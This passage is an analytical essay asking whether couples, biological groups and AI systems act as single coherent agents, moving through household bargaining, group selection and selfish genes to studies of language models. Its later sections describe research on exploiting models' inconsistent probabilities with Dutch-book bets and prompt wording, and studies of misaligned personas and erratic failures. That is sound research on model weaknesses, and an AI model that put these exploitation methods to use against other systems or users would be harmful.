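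Spouses may often differ in patience. *Consume now or later?*, a study of household spending over time, assumes that each person discounts the future at a constant rate. It finds that letting this rate differ between spouses is enough to explain the choices of 98.4 percent of its sample, although its data cover only a short period.

### Exploiting an efficient couple

In theory, an outsider who could change the spouses' bargaining weights could pump goods out of an efficient couple. Suppose a wife drinks only tea, her husband drinks only coffee, and they jointly own 100 pounds of each. Each spouse's utility is the logarithm of the amount of their own drink available to them. Whoever has the better job offer gets twice the other's bargaining weight.

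| Who has the better job offer | Trade the couple accepts | Tea afterwards | Coffee afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 20 pounds of coffee for 15 of tea | 115 | 80 |
| Husband | 20 pounds of tea for 15 of coffee | 95 | 95 |

Each choice is Pareto efficient when the couple makes it, since refusing would leave one of them worse off. Yet after two trades they have lost 5 pounds of tea and 5 of coffee. If they had given each spouse's preferences a fixed weight, they would have refused at least one of the trades. They would also have avoided this loss if each had owned their own drink, because the husband would have vetoed the first trade.

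To profit, the outsider would have to spend less on changing the weight than the trades bring in. The studies show that weights respond to pensions, pay, divorce laws and the ratio of men to women, but governments control many of these, and nobody controls the ratio. If spouses keep most of their promises, small changes in their prospects may not move the weight. None of this evidence shows anyone exploiting couples in this way as a business.

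If the Canadian and Russian results are right, ordinary couples waste little at any given moment and still have no fixed utility function. Efficient bargaining from week to week would then not be enough to make a group act like a single maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell's argument would lead us to expect spouses to go further and sign contracts that fix their weights in advance. The American evidence suggests that they do so only partly.

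Soares's claim was about members who are good at making and keeping deals, so this evidence doesn't refute it. The wives in Burkina Faso couldn't exchange their land for a reliable income, and the farmers in Ghana couldn't enforce their claims to fallow plots. In most countries, spouses can't sign away the right to leave. Members who could make more binding commitments, for instance by running code that the others can inspect, might avoid these losses, but we can't tell from studies of households how many of the losses would remain.

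## Evidence from biology: selection on groups and on their members

Few composite systems act as one agent as reliably as an organism, whose cells can't leave it. The ancestors of those cells lived on their own, and each cell carries thousands of genes, not all of which benefit from the same outcomes. Yet biologists can predict much of what an animal does by assuming that it is trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Cells and genes can't make contracts, so natural selection must have produced this unity in some other way.

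The level of selection is the level at which differences in success decide what persists. Selection can act within a group, when some members leave more offspring than others, and between groups, when some groups leave more offspring than others. These two kinds of selection can favor opposing traits.

### Selection at two levels

In a simple model, there are two groups of 100 animals. Some animals are cooperators, who help everyone in their group, and the rest are freeloaders. A freeloader has 2 offspring plus 5 times the share of cooperators in its group. A cooperator in the same group has 1 fewer because of the help it gives. Offspring are the same type as their parents.

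| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 5 | 2 | |
| Offspring per freeloader | 6 | 3 | |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 400 of 520 (77%) | 40 of 280 (14%) | 440 of 800 (55%) |

The cooperators lose ground in both groups, yet their overall share rises, because the group with more of them grows much faster.

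In 1972 George Price published an equation that separates the two effects. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, write it as

w̄ · Δp = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E[Cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)]

Here Δp is the change in the cooperators' overall share, and w̄ is the average number of offspring, which is 4. Group i has an average of wᵢ offspring per member and a share pᵢ of cooperators. Member j of that group has wᵢⱼ offspring, and pᵢⱼ is 1 if that member is a cooperator and 0 if it is a freeloader. Covariance (Cov) measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average over groups.

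The first term measures selection between groups. Group 1 has 1.2 more offspring per member than the overall average and a cooperator share 0.3 above average, and group 2 is below average by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, and dividing by 4 gives +0.09. The second term measures selection within groups. Cooperators have one fewer offspring than their neighbors, which gives a covariance of −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16 in each group, or −0.04 after dividing by 4. The sum is +0.05, which is the rise in the cooperator share from 50 to 55 percent.

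This rise won't last if the groups stay apart, because freeloaders keep gaining within each group and will eventually take over both. Cooperators survive in the long run only if something keeps producing groups with different shares of cooperators, or stops freeloaders from benefiting from the cooperators around them.

### When separate organisms become one

Biologists call it a major evolutionary transition when organisms that once lived separately form a new, larger unit. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues for this definition in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (2022), over looser ones that also include events such as the origin of language. The members may be close relatives, as when single cells gave rise to animals, or unrelated, as when two kinds of simple cell merged to form the complex cell from which animals and plants descend. Either way, selection between the new units has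 to outweigh selection within them before the units can evolve adaptations of their own.

It isn't clear that evolution has any general tendency to produce such units. Many-celled life has evolved at least sixteen times, which suggests the change is not a fluke. But bacteria and similar simple cells are still the most abundant organisms on Earth, and the vast majority of their lineages never made a transition. Okasha also warns against treating partial cooperation as a stage on the way to full unity, since it may be stable. This record gives only weak support to the forecast that composite systems will drift towards acting as one agent.

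### How members lose the chance to compete

Frank (2003) argues in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* that two main forces make members of a group cooperate. One is kinship, because a gene that makes its carrier help relatives also helps copies of itself. The other is anything that prevents members from gaining at each other's expense, so that they can do better only by helping the group.

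Fair meiosis is the oldest known example of the second force. Animals usually carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, passes on one of the two at random, so a gene can't spread at the expense of its counterpart on the other copy. It spreads only if the whole body leaves more offspring. This is the coin flip from Diamond's example, repeated for every egg and sperm. Frank compares fair meiosis to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for society without knowing what position they will have.

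An animal also begins life as a single cell, so all its cells share the same genes except for new mutations. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the eggs or sperm carry the same genes. Leo Buss thought that mutant cell lines would still arise often enough to compete for a place among the eggs and sperm, and that animals stopped them by setting aside the cells that become eggs and sperm early in development. John Maynard Smith thought that the single-cell start made such competition too rare to matter.

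One strain can benefit at another's expense when a body doesn't grow from a single cell, as in slime molds. Around 100,000 cells that have been feeding separately come together and form a stalk with spores on top. The stalk cells don't reproduce, and several studies have found strains that contribute more than their share of spores and less than their share of stalk.

Worker honeybees can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males, but they police one another by destroying these eggs. On the scale that Frank uses, a worker's relatedness is 1 to her own sons, 1/2 to the queen's sons, and 1/4 + 1/(2n) to her sisters' sons, where n is the number of males the queen has mated with. If the queen has ten mates, the last figure is 0.3. Each worker's genes therefore spread best if she lays eggs herself and destroys those of her sisters. When all the workers destroy each other's eggs, nearly all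 the males are the queen's sons. In experiments, honeybee workers selectively removed eggs laid by other workers. Worker-laid males are also rare in other species whose queens mate many times, but they are sometimes common in species whose queens mate once.

Frank noted that this policing shifts reproduction from the workers to the queen, which doesn't in itself make the colony more productive. The colony gains if the workers stop laying eggs and put the effort into other work, but he knew of no direct evidence that they had evolved to do so.

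### When policing spreads

Frank also gives a simple model of policing that does protect a group's output. If competing costs an individual nothing, its fitness is

(1 − ca) · [ā + (1 − ā) · z/z̄] · [1 − (1 − ā) · z̄]

Here a is the individual's effort at policing, c is the cost of that effort, and z is how hard it competes. Bars mark group averages. The first factor is what the individual has left after policing. The second is its share of the group's resources, of which a fraction ā is divided equally and the rest goes to members in proportion to how hard they compete. The third is the group's output, which competition reduces unless policing stops it.

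Without policing, competition settles at z = 1 − r, where r is an individual's average relatedness to its group, itself included. Everyone's fitness is then r. In a group of four unrelated members, r is 1/4, so competition destroys three quarters of what the group could have produced. Policing spreads from a low level when

r < 1 − c

In this group, policing spreads at any cost below 0.75 because there is a lot of waste to prevent. Among near-clones with r = 0.95, it spreads only at a cost below 0.05. So policing evolves more easily when group members are less related.

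In the model, group members often put more effort into competing as policing increases, because some of that effort goes into evading the policing. Frank compares them to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure balances the water around them but makes them burst at the surface. A well-policed group may therefore look harmonious even though, if the policing stopped, its members would do more damage than those of an unpoliced group.

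### When a group counts as a maximizing agent

Gardner and Grafen's *Capturing the superorganism* (2009) gives an exact test of when biologists may treat a group as a single agent. The agent's strategy is the group's phenotype (its observable structure and behavior), and its objective is the group's expected reproductive success, which takes the place of expected utility. Anyone can describe any group this way, so Gardner and Grafen ask whether the description correctly predicts how natural selection changes gene frequencies. They look for six links between the description and those changes.

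| Link | Clones | Fully repressed competition | Any other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all groups are optimal, selection changes no gene's frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all groups are optimal, no rare new variant can spread | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all groups fall equally short, selection changes no gene's frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all groups fall equally short, some rare new variant could spread | Yes | No | No |
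| If groups differ, each gene's change follows from its covariance with group success | Yes | Yes | No |
| If no gene is changing and no new variant could spread, all groups are optimal | Yes | No | No |

The two groups of cooperators and freeloaders show why the links fail in the last column. A group of only cooperators would be optimal, with 6 offspring per member. But one freeloader among 99 cooperators would have almost 7 offspring, so freeloading would spread.

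When members differ genetically but all have the same expected success, two links in the argument still fail. A better group might need a particular mixture of new variants, and the few animals carrying them may not end up in the same group. Clones don't have this problem because they all carry the same new variants.

The theorem doesn't explain where the repression comes from. Gardner and Grafen argue that policing and similar mechanisms are causes rather than examples of group adaptation, because a group can't evolve as an agent until these mechanisms are in place. Honeybee policing evolved because it benefited the genes of individual workers, and what benefits those genes need not be best for the colony. Similarly, David and John needed a way to enforce a contract before it could make them act as one.

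### Objections and an extension to insect castes

Okasha and Paternotte accept this approach but question whether clones are the best case. Suppose some members of a clonal group get more help than others and so have more offspring. Selection changes nothing within the group, because all the members have the same genes. But if a harmless mutation arose in the favored members, it would spread. If such possible variants count, the links hold exactly when all the members of each group have equal expected success. Repression guarantees this, but cloning doesn't.

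If only existing variants count, clones have the advantage. In a population of animals of types A and B, groups of four with two of each type (AABB) might leave more offspring than AAAA or BBBB groups. If both types gain equally from the mixture, neither becomes more common. The groups then differ in success but no gene changes in frequency, so the fifth link fails.

Their other concern is that the links can hold by accident. The biologist George Williams distinguished a fleet herd of deer from a herd of fleet deer. Suppose fast deer make up 80 percent of one herd and 20 percent of another of the same size, and that a fast deer has 3 offspring and a slow one has 2 in either herd. The overall share of fast deer rises from 50 to 60 percent. Price's equation attributes 3.6 of those 10 points to selection between herds, although a deer's herd has no effect on how many offspring it has.

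Contextual analysis avoids this by comparing animals of the same type in different groups. It finds no group effect among the deer. For the cooperators, it splits the 5-point rise into about +11 points from group effects and −6 from individual ones, whereas Price's equation gives +9 and −4. So how much of a change comes from each level depends partly on how one defines the levels, though the total doesn't. Okasha and Paternotte conclude that a group has adaptations in Williams's sense only if something prevents its members from competing. A clone of aphids that never interact could pass Gardner and Grafen's test without working as a group.

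Gardner and Grafen's model also treated all members as interchangeable, so it left out the insect colonies that the biologist William Wheeler called "superorganisms" in 1911. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) added castes. In its model, each colony has one queen, who does all the reproducing, and sterile workers. All six links hold, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. The queen and workers must be related, because otherwise nobody passes on the workers' genes and selection can't improve the workers' contribution, but any relatedness above zero is enough. This may help explain why queens in many of these species evolved to mate with several males after the castes had become fixed.

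If workers can lay eggs, or if a colony has several queens, all six links fail. This rules out most real colonies, strictly speaking even those of honeybees, since biologists have found complete reproductive monopoly by one queen only in some stingless bees and some ants. Gardner and Grafen reply that the theory of individual adaptation also rests on assumptions that no species meets perfectly, and that treating a colony as an agent is reasonable when competition inside it has a negligible effect. That seems fair, but whether a colony counts as an agent then becomes a matter of degree, which the theorems don't measure. Twyman and Gardner also leave out disputes over the sex ratio. Ant, bee and wasp workers can be more closely related to the colony's young females than to its males, while the queen is equally related to both, and the resulting conflict can harm the colony substantially.

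### Genes that work against the body

Fair meiosis has exceptions too. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) describes stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even when the organism suffers. Biologists once considered them oddities but now find them across the tree of life, according to *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026). Some get into more than half of the eggs or sperm, and others copy themselves to new places in the genome. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, stop the plant from making pollen. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds, not pollen, so stopping pollen production doesn't reduce the transmission of these genes.

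Genomic imprinting makes a few hundred mammalian genes more active, or active only, when they are inherited from one particular parent. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten, 2022) presents the biologist David Haig's explanation, using the example of a gene that makes a fetus draw more nourishment from its mother. Suppose the extra food would give the fetus 0.1 more surviving offspring on average, and a later sibling 0.3 fewer. The sibling has an even chance of carrying the fetus's maternal copy of the gene, so that copy loses 0.05 on balance (0.1 − 0.15). If the sibling will have a different father, the paternal copy gains the full 0.1. Haig showed that the stable result is for one copy to become inactive while the other stays active, and the evidence mostly fits his theory.

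In *Genomic Imprinting*, Haig likens maximizing fitness to maximizing a utility function, and is interested in cases where agents within one body have different fitness functions. He has come to see the organism as an arbiter among factions, and thinks it can be well adapted without being optimal by any single standard. Such an organism would be orderly without maximizing one utility function.

In biology, as in the coherence theorems, talk of agents is shorthand. The geneticist Brian Charlesworth complained that genes don't "want" anything and that evolution is only a change in the frequencies of variants. Ågren and Patten recommend using the language of agents to find hypotheses, then testing them with ordinary population genetics.

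In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha argues that biologists may treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits all evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. In a review of the book, Wilson objects that if this condition allows no exceptions, probably no organism meets it. If unity is a matter of degree, the condition no longer provides a clear point at which to stop treating the organism as the agent and start treating its genes as agents.

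### The parliament of genes

The usual argument for treating an organism as a single unit goes back to the biologist Egbert Leigh, who in 1977 compared the genome to a parliament that keeps small groups from benefiting themselves by harming the rest. A gene that harms the body also harms nearly all the other genes in it, so a mutation in any of those genes can spread if it suppresses the harmful one.

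*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models this contest. A selfish gene changes some trait of its carriers so that (1 + t)/2 of their offspring inherit it instead of half, but the change reduces the number of those offspring by a fraction c. The gene spreads if t(1 − c) > c. A suppressor spreads if it reduces its carriers' offspring by a fraction smaller than c.

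Suppose, as in one of their simulations, that c is half of t and that a suppressor reduces its carriers' fitness by 10 percent. A selfish gene with t = 0.1 gets into 55 percent of its carriers' offspring and reduces the carriers' fitness by 5 percent, so a suppressor doesn't spread and this mild distortion can persist. One with t = 0.4 gets into 70 percent and reduces fitness by 20 percent, so a suppressor spreads and the selfish gene dies out. Selection among selfish genes favors versions with higher t, which pushes them over the threshold at which suppressors spread.

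The result depends on suppression reducing fitness only slightly and on suppressors arising often enough. Scott and West think that silencing a single gene usually has little effect on fitness. When they modelled selfish genes and suppressors arising continually across the genome, the suppressors generally prevailed over the selfish genes, regardless of the genome's size or the mutation rate.

This majority is more reliable than the shifting majorities among the three housemates. Most genes have the same fair chance of being passed on, so whatever helps one of them by helping the body reproduce also helps the others, and their majority doesn't cycle. In dealings with relatives, the genome can divide more evenly, into genes from the mother and genes from the father. Even so, Scott and West found the same pattern when they modeled an imprinted gene that affects helping.

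Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, also conclude that the organism can remain the main fitness-maximizing agent. They distinguish selfish elements that distort a trait of the body from those that distort only transmission. A gene that disables rival sperm, for instance, increases its own transmission but gains nothing from changing most of what the body does, such as how the animal forages or fights. Scott and West point out that one such gene, found in fruit flies, would benefit as much as any other from a healthier fly.

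Cancer shows that the defenses can fail within a single life. Tumor cells usually die with their host, but they can multiply so fast that selection among cells outpaces selection among bodies. Mice and humans get cancer at roughly similar rates, although humans have many more cells and live much longer. Frank cites Leonard Nunney's suggestion that larger, longer-lived animals have evolved stronger controls on cell growth.

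### What selection rewards

Selection between the two groups of cooperators and freeloaders was more than twice as strong as selection within them, but it wasn't enough to unify either group. Bodies and some insect colonies differ because their members have few ways left to gain at each other's expense. They reach coherence without the bargaining that Soares described, since fair meiosis doesn't depend on an agreement between chromosomes. Wherever selection acts on a whole, as when training scores a neural network's output, it is worth checking both the strength of that selection and whether the parts can still gain at each other's expense.

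Selection on a group also doesn't reliably produce the protections the group needs against competition among its members. Many animals carry useful microbes, which may harm their host by competing to be passed on to its offspring. If a host made transmission random, the microbes would no longer gain by competing, but they would take generations to evolve to compete less. Frank notes that the host itself gains nothing in the meantime, so random transmission may never spread.

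Natural selection is harsher than a money pump in one respect. An animal's success depends on how many offspring it leaves compared with its rivals, so passing up a gain is as bad as suffering a loss of the same size. This largely removes the difference between weak and strong efficiency, on which Soares and Wentworth disagreed.

Selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves, whereas a money pump leaves the chooser worse off by its own preferences. Selection acts against an animal with circular preferences among three foods only if the animal meets the foods in an order that leads it around the circle and has fewer offspring as a result. A perfectly consistent animal that preferred not to breed would leave no offspring. Wilson lists intransitive choice among six phenomena that Okasha examines because adaptive and rational behavior seem to differ in them.

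Selection can also stop changing a population while many of its offspring still die. Okasha and Paternotte describe a gene with two variants, A and B, where only animals with one of each survive. Fair meiosis separates the variants in every generation, so a quarter of the offspring are AA and a quarter are BB. This half of each generation dies, yet neither variant becomes more common. Okasha finds no general proof that natural selection maximizes fitness, even for individual organisms, and he concludes that the case for treating organisms as maximizers has to rest on observation.

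## Where the pressure falls in AI systems

AI developers can choose the level at which selection acts, whereas no one chooses it in natural evolution. Developers can score a system's final answer, replace a model that performs badly, or rewrite the program that coordinates several models. Composite AI systems therefore differ in what people correct, who bears a loss, and whether their members can bargain with each other.

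| System | What people correct | Who bears a loss | Whether members can bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained end to end | The whole network, according to its output | Its user or owner | No known way to make or keep a deal |
| Ensemble of models that vote | The voting rule, or a member that performs badly | Whoever relies on the combined answer | Usually not, because each answers separately |
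| Team of agents under one owner | The agents' roles and the program that coordinates them | The owner or a customer | They can exchange messages, but the owner sets the terms |
| Agents of different owners that trade | Each agent separately | The owner whose agent made the bad trade | Yes, if something enforces their agreements |

End-to-end training adjusts all of a network's parameters together, according to how they affect the score of its output. It doesn't reward components separately, so none has an obvious way to gain while another loses. In this respect a network is like a body in which fair meiosis represses competition between genes, and we should expect any coherence to appear in the whole network. But training usually scores answers one at a time, so inconsistency between answers to two different prompts may not lower the network's score.

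### A network as a pool of subagents

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a network as a group of subagents and ask when all of them benefit from belonging to it. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word the network will write. Its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so the theory assumes that a subagent wants whatever it is likely to produce. The network's own distribution is

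P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights βᵢ add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lee and colleagues multiply probabilities because networks compute a score for each word and then exponentiate the scores, so adding the scores of several components amounts to multiplying their probabilities. A subagent gains from the pooling if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution.

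Suppose two subagents with equal weights both favor the word "tea" but disagree about the alternatives.

| Next word | First subagent | Second subagent | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 80% | 80% | 93.5% | 80% |
| Coffee | 19.6% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Water | 0.4% | 19.6% | 3.3% | 10% |

Each subagent alone has an expected utility of −0.52. Multiplying raises this to −0.44 for both, because it moves probability from the words they disagree about to the one they both favor. Averaging lowers it to −0.89.

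Lee and colleagues prove that multiplying can make every subagent strictly better off only if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, the pooled probability always lies between the subagents' own, so for at least one of them, pooling moves probability away from the outcome it favors. Averaging never helps one subagent without hurting another, however many outcomes there are. It is equivalent to picking a subagent at random and letting it decide, which Ngo considered too inefficient for his coalitions.

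It isn't clear that a network's components are agents. In this theory, any distribution that gives every outcome some chance counts as an agent, so a loaded die would qualify even though it doesn't pursue anything or respond to a loss. Lee and colleagues also prove that any such distribution can be split into any number of distinct subagents. With two equally weighted subagents, for instance, we can choose almost any distribution for the first and then find a second that makes up the difference. The existence of a split therefore isn't evidence of real subagents, just as we couldn't tell from the pizza orders which two people were ordering. Researchers can divide a network's parameters into simpler components, but a component that handles verb endings, for example, need not have goals.

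Lee and colleagues prove that, for small changes, drawing out a hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than only reinforcing a friendly one, a claim that experiments could test. But their analysis covers only a single choice in a single context. Any one set of probabilities ranks the available words consistently, so we can look for incoherence only by comparing answers to different prompts.

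### How consistent a single model's choices are

An early benchmark, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), found few violations of transitivity. It tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on choices between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. It used five sets of gambles and six ways of writing the numbers, for 60,000 choices in all.

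Because the models' answers vary, Song and colleagues tested two probabilistic versions of transitivity. Under one, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C must pick A over C at least half the time. Under the other, the model must answer as if it drew a consistent ranking at random for each choice. Only 11 of 600 tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, all in models tuned for chat or following instructions. Six of the 11 used prompts that gave the chances as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize. These models are now old, and each test had only 20 answers per pair of gambles.

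In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve newer models pairs of investment portfolios, described by expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. All of them favored portfolios with higher returns and lower risk. The share of portfolio trios that could have revealed a preference cycle but did not ranged from 86 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100 percent for four of the models.

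The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly inferior to the other two. The addition should not affect the odds of choosing one of the original portfolios over the other. On a scale where 1 means no effect and 0.5 means the odds change threefold, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For continuity and independence, it instructs the model to maximize money, so those scores partly measure how well the model follows an instruction. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) reports that this work found widespread violations, but fewer in models that reasoned for longer.

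Andrews proposes building tests from representation theorems. Some of these theorems state exactly when a finite set of answers could have come from a chooser with some utility function, some set of probabilities, or both. If a model passes, no other test of the same answers can show that it is inconsistent. Economists applied this kind of test to the Russian couples' choices within a budget. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 out of 1 on a measure of this kind, though each choice involved only two goods.

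### Several rankings in one model

A wider range of questions reveals more cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Such cycles persisted when the wording and order of the options stayed the same, and no single ranking with independent random noise could explain them.

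Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that draws one of up to five rankings at random for each answer. In most cases it predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The number of rankings varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

They compare a language model to a parliament, but claim only that it behaves as if it had several rankings. They have no independent evidence that these rankings exist inside it. On the questions about cities, two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B place Denver third by population, and the main one places it 41st. This looks more like unreliable memory than a dispute between members with different goals.

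The cycles also count against a simple version of Lee and colleagues' theory. When probabilities are multiplied with fixed weights, the network's odds between two options satisfy

log [P(a) / P(b)] = Σ βᵢ · log [Pᵢ(a) / Pᵢ(b)]

If each subagent's log-odds are the difference between fixed scores for a and b, so are the network's, which gives it a single ranking and no cycles. Drawing a ranking at random instead amounts to averaging the subagents' probabilities, which can produce cycles. But by Lee and colleagues' theorem, the subagents could not then all gain from being pooled. The theory could still accommodate the cycles if the weights changed between prompts.

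### Which inconsistencies someone could exploit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a bettor could earn from 15 models' inconsistent forecasts. They asked each model about a stock's return the next day, with each question in a separate session. In one case, the model gave a 40.00 percent chance that the return would fall in one range, 38.33 percent for the next range up, and 81.67 percent for the two ranges combined. At prices matching those forecasts, a bettor could trade tickets that pay $1 if correct, buying one on each of the two ranges for 78.33 cents in total, selling one on the combined range for 81.67 cents, and keeping 3.34 cents whatever the return.

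The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The bets were hypothetical, so these figures only measure the models' inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase the profit about tenfold. Even mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent raised it significantly.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. The separate sessions therefore resemble Christensen's couple, who placed bets without conferring and paid for them from one account. A network may be fairly coherent within a session but still exploitable across sessions. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that training could reward consistency across groups of related answers, whereas rewarding individual answers doesn't necessarily encourage it.

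Andrews advises testing a model in one role at a time, because it isn't clear that a weather forecaster and a stock analyst played by the same model should agree. That is reasonable for judging rationality, but if the two roles offer different prices on the same event and one company covers both roles' losses, a bettor can profit by trading with both.

Sensitivity to wording can be exploited in the same way. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checks whether a model's probabilities attach to events or to their descriptions. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance that a number will be even and a 60 percent chance that it will be divisible by two. A bettor who can trade at both prices can buy a $1 bet on "even" for 50 cents, sell one on "divisible by two" for 60, and keep 10 cents whatever the number is. If the model only writes a report, the inconsistency remains, but nobody can use it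 to collect a sure profit.

Some sensitivity is harmless even when the choice is real. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models strongly favored one letter, which cost nothing because either letter bought the same portfolio. The bias could become costly if the portfolios differed slightly, because a seller could repeatedly put the worse one under the favored letter. The models' perfect record of preferring better portfolios doesn't rule this out, since Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders to remove the bias.

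Some evidence suggests that training for performance makes the whole network more coherent. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues, who found that training models to forecast accurately also reduced exploitable inconsistencies, though the training did not target them. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. General ability could explain both results. For a single network, then, the evidence favors a limited version of the view that the whole becomes coherent, one that allows for exploitable gaps where training doesn't compare one answer with another.

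### The "hot mess" study

Research from Anthropic's fellows program seems to point the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

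Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. They concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

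In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objected that the study switches between this technical measure and the ordinary meaning of "incoherence," and called the technical definition uninteresting. In reply, one of the study's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and promised revisions.

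Variance across repeated attempts is different from incoherence in the theorems' sense. A model that always gives the same circular preferences has no variance, but someone could take its money through a series of trades it would accept. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers across five attempts 95 percent of the time, and its forecasts were still open to Dutch books. Conversely, a coherent chooser who flips a coin between two equally good options will vary from one attempt to the next.

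The measure is also a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, variance's share of the error rises from 20 to 50 percent, even though total error falls to a fifth of what it was.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models, so they can't support conclusions about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the variance combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The hot mess study is good evidence that long tasks produce erratic errors. But it provides little evidence about whether a model's preferences fit one utility function, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that training makes forecasts more coherent.

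### Models that vote

An ensemble can remove some of this scatter. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averaging ten answers left about a tenth of it, but bias didn't change. Combining answers from different models might also cancel some bias, although Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that more capable models make more similar errors.

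Averaging forecasts can also make them harder to exploit. The largest guaranteed profit against the average forecast is never more than the average of the largest guaranteed profits against the individual forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar averaged five answers from GPT-OSS-120B and found only a modest improvement, because the answers were nearly always the same.

Majority voting does not guarantee this. Suppose three models review a contract dispute in which compensation is due only if there was both a breach and damage.

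| | Was there a breach? | Was there damage? | Is compensation due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model is consistent, but the ensemble finds both a breach and damage and still denies compensation. Replacing the least accurate model would not fix this, because the inconsistency comes from the voting rule.

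The closest evidence on cycles comes from AI benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats six measures, including accuracy, speed and output length, as voters that rank language models. It finds at least one Condorcet cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. This count is generous, because a subject is included if any three models form a cycle under any three of the measures. More importantly, the cycles are in how the measures rank models, not in any model's own preferences.

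There appears to be no published experiment that has different models vote on the same options and compares cycles in the group's choices with cycles in the individual models' choices. Theory suggests that a voting ensemble can be exploitable even if every member is coherent, but nobody seems to know how often this happens with real models. How often it happens probably depends on how much the models disagree, because copies that share one ranking can't produce a cycle.

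### A team of rivals

A team's owner can also give some members a veto. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe such a system of more than 50 agents, which they built at the company Isotopes AI for work such as financial analysis. Planners decide how to do a task, executors write and run the code, and critics check plans, code and results against criteria the team sets in advance. The agents share a goal but have opposing incentives. For example, the planner pushes for completeness, while the executor pushes for something practical.

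A critic agent can reject work even if every other agent approves it, and the team then tries again before the user sees anything. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues contrast this with a simpler design in which one agent hands out subtasks and collects the results. In that design, if one subagent assumes that the financial year ends in December and another assumes March, the agent that combines their work may never detect the conflict.

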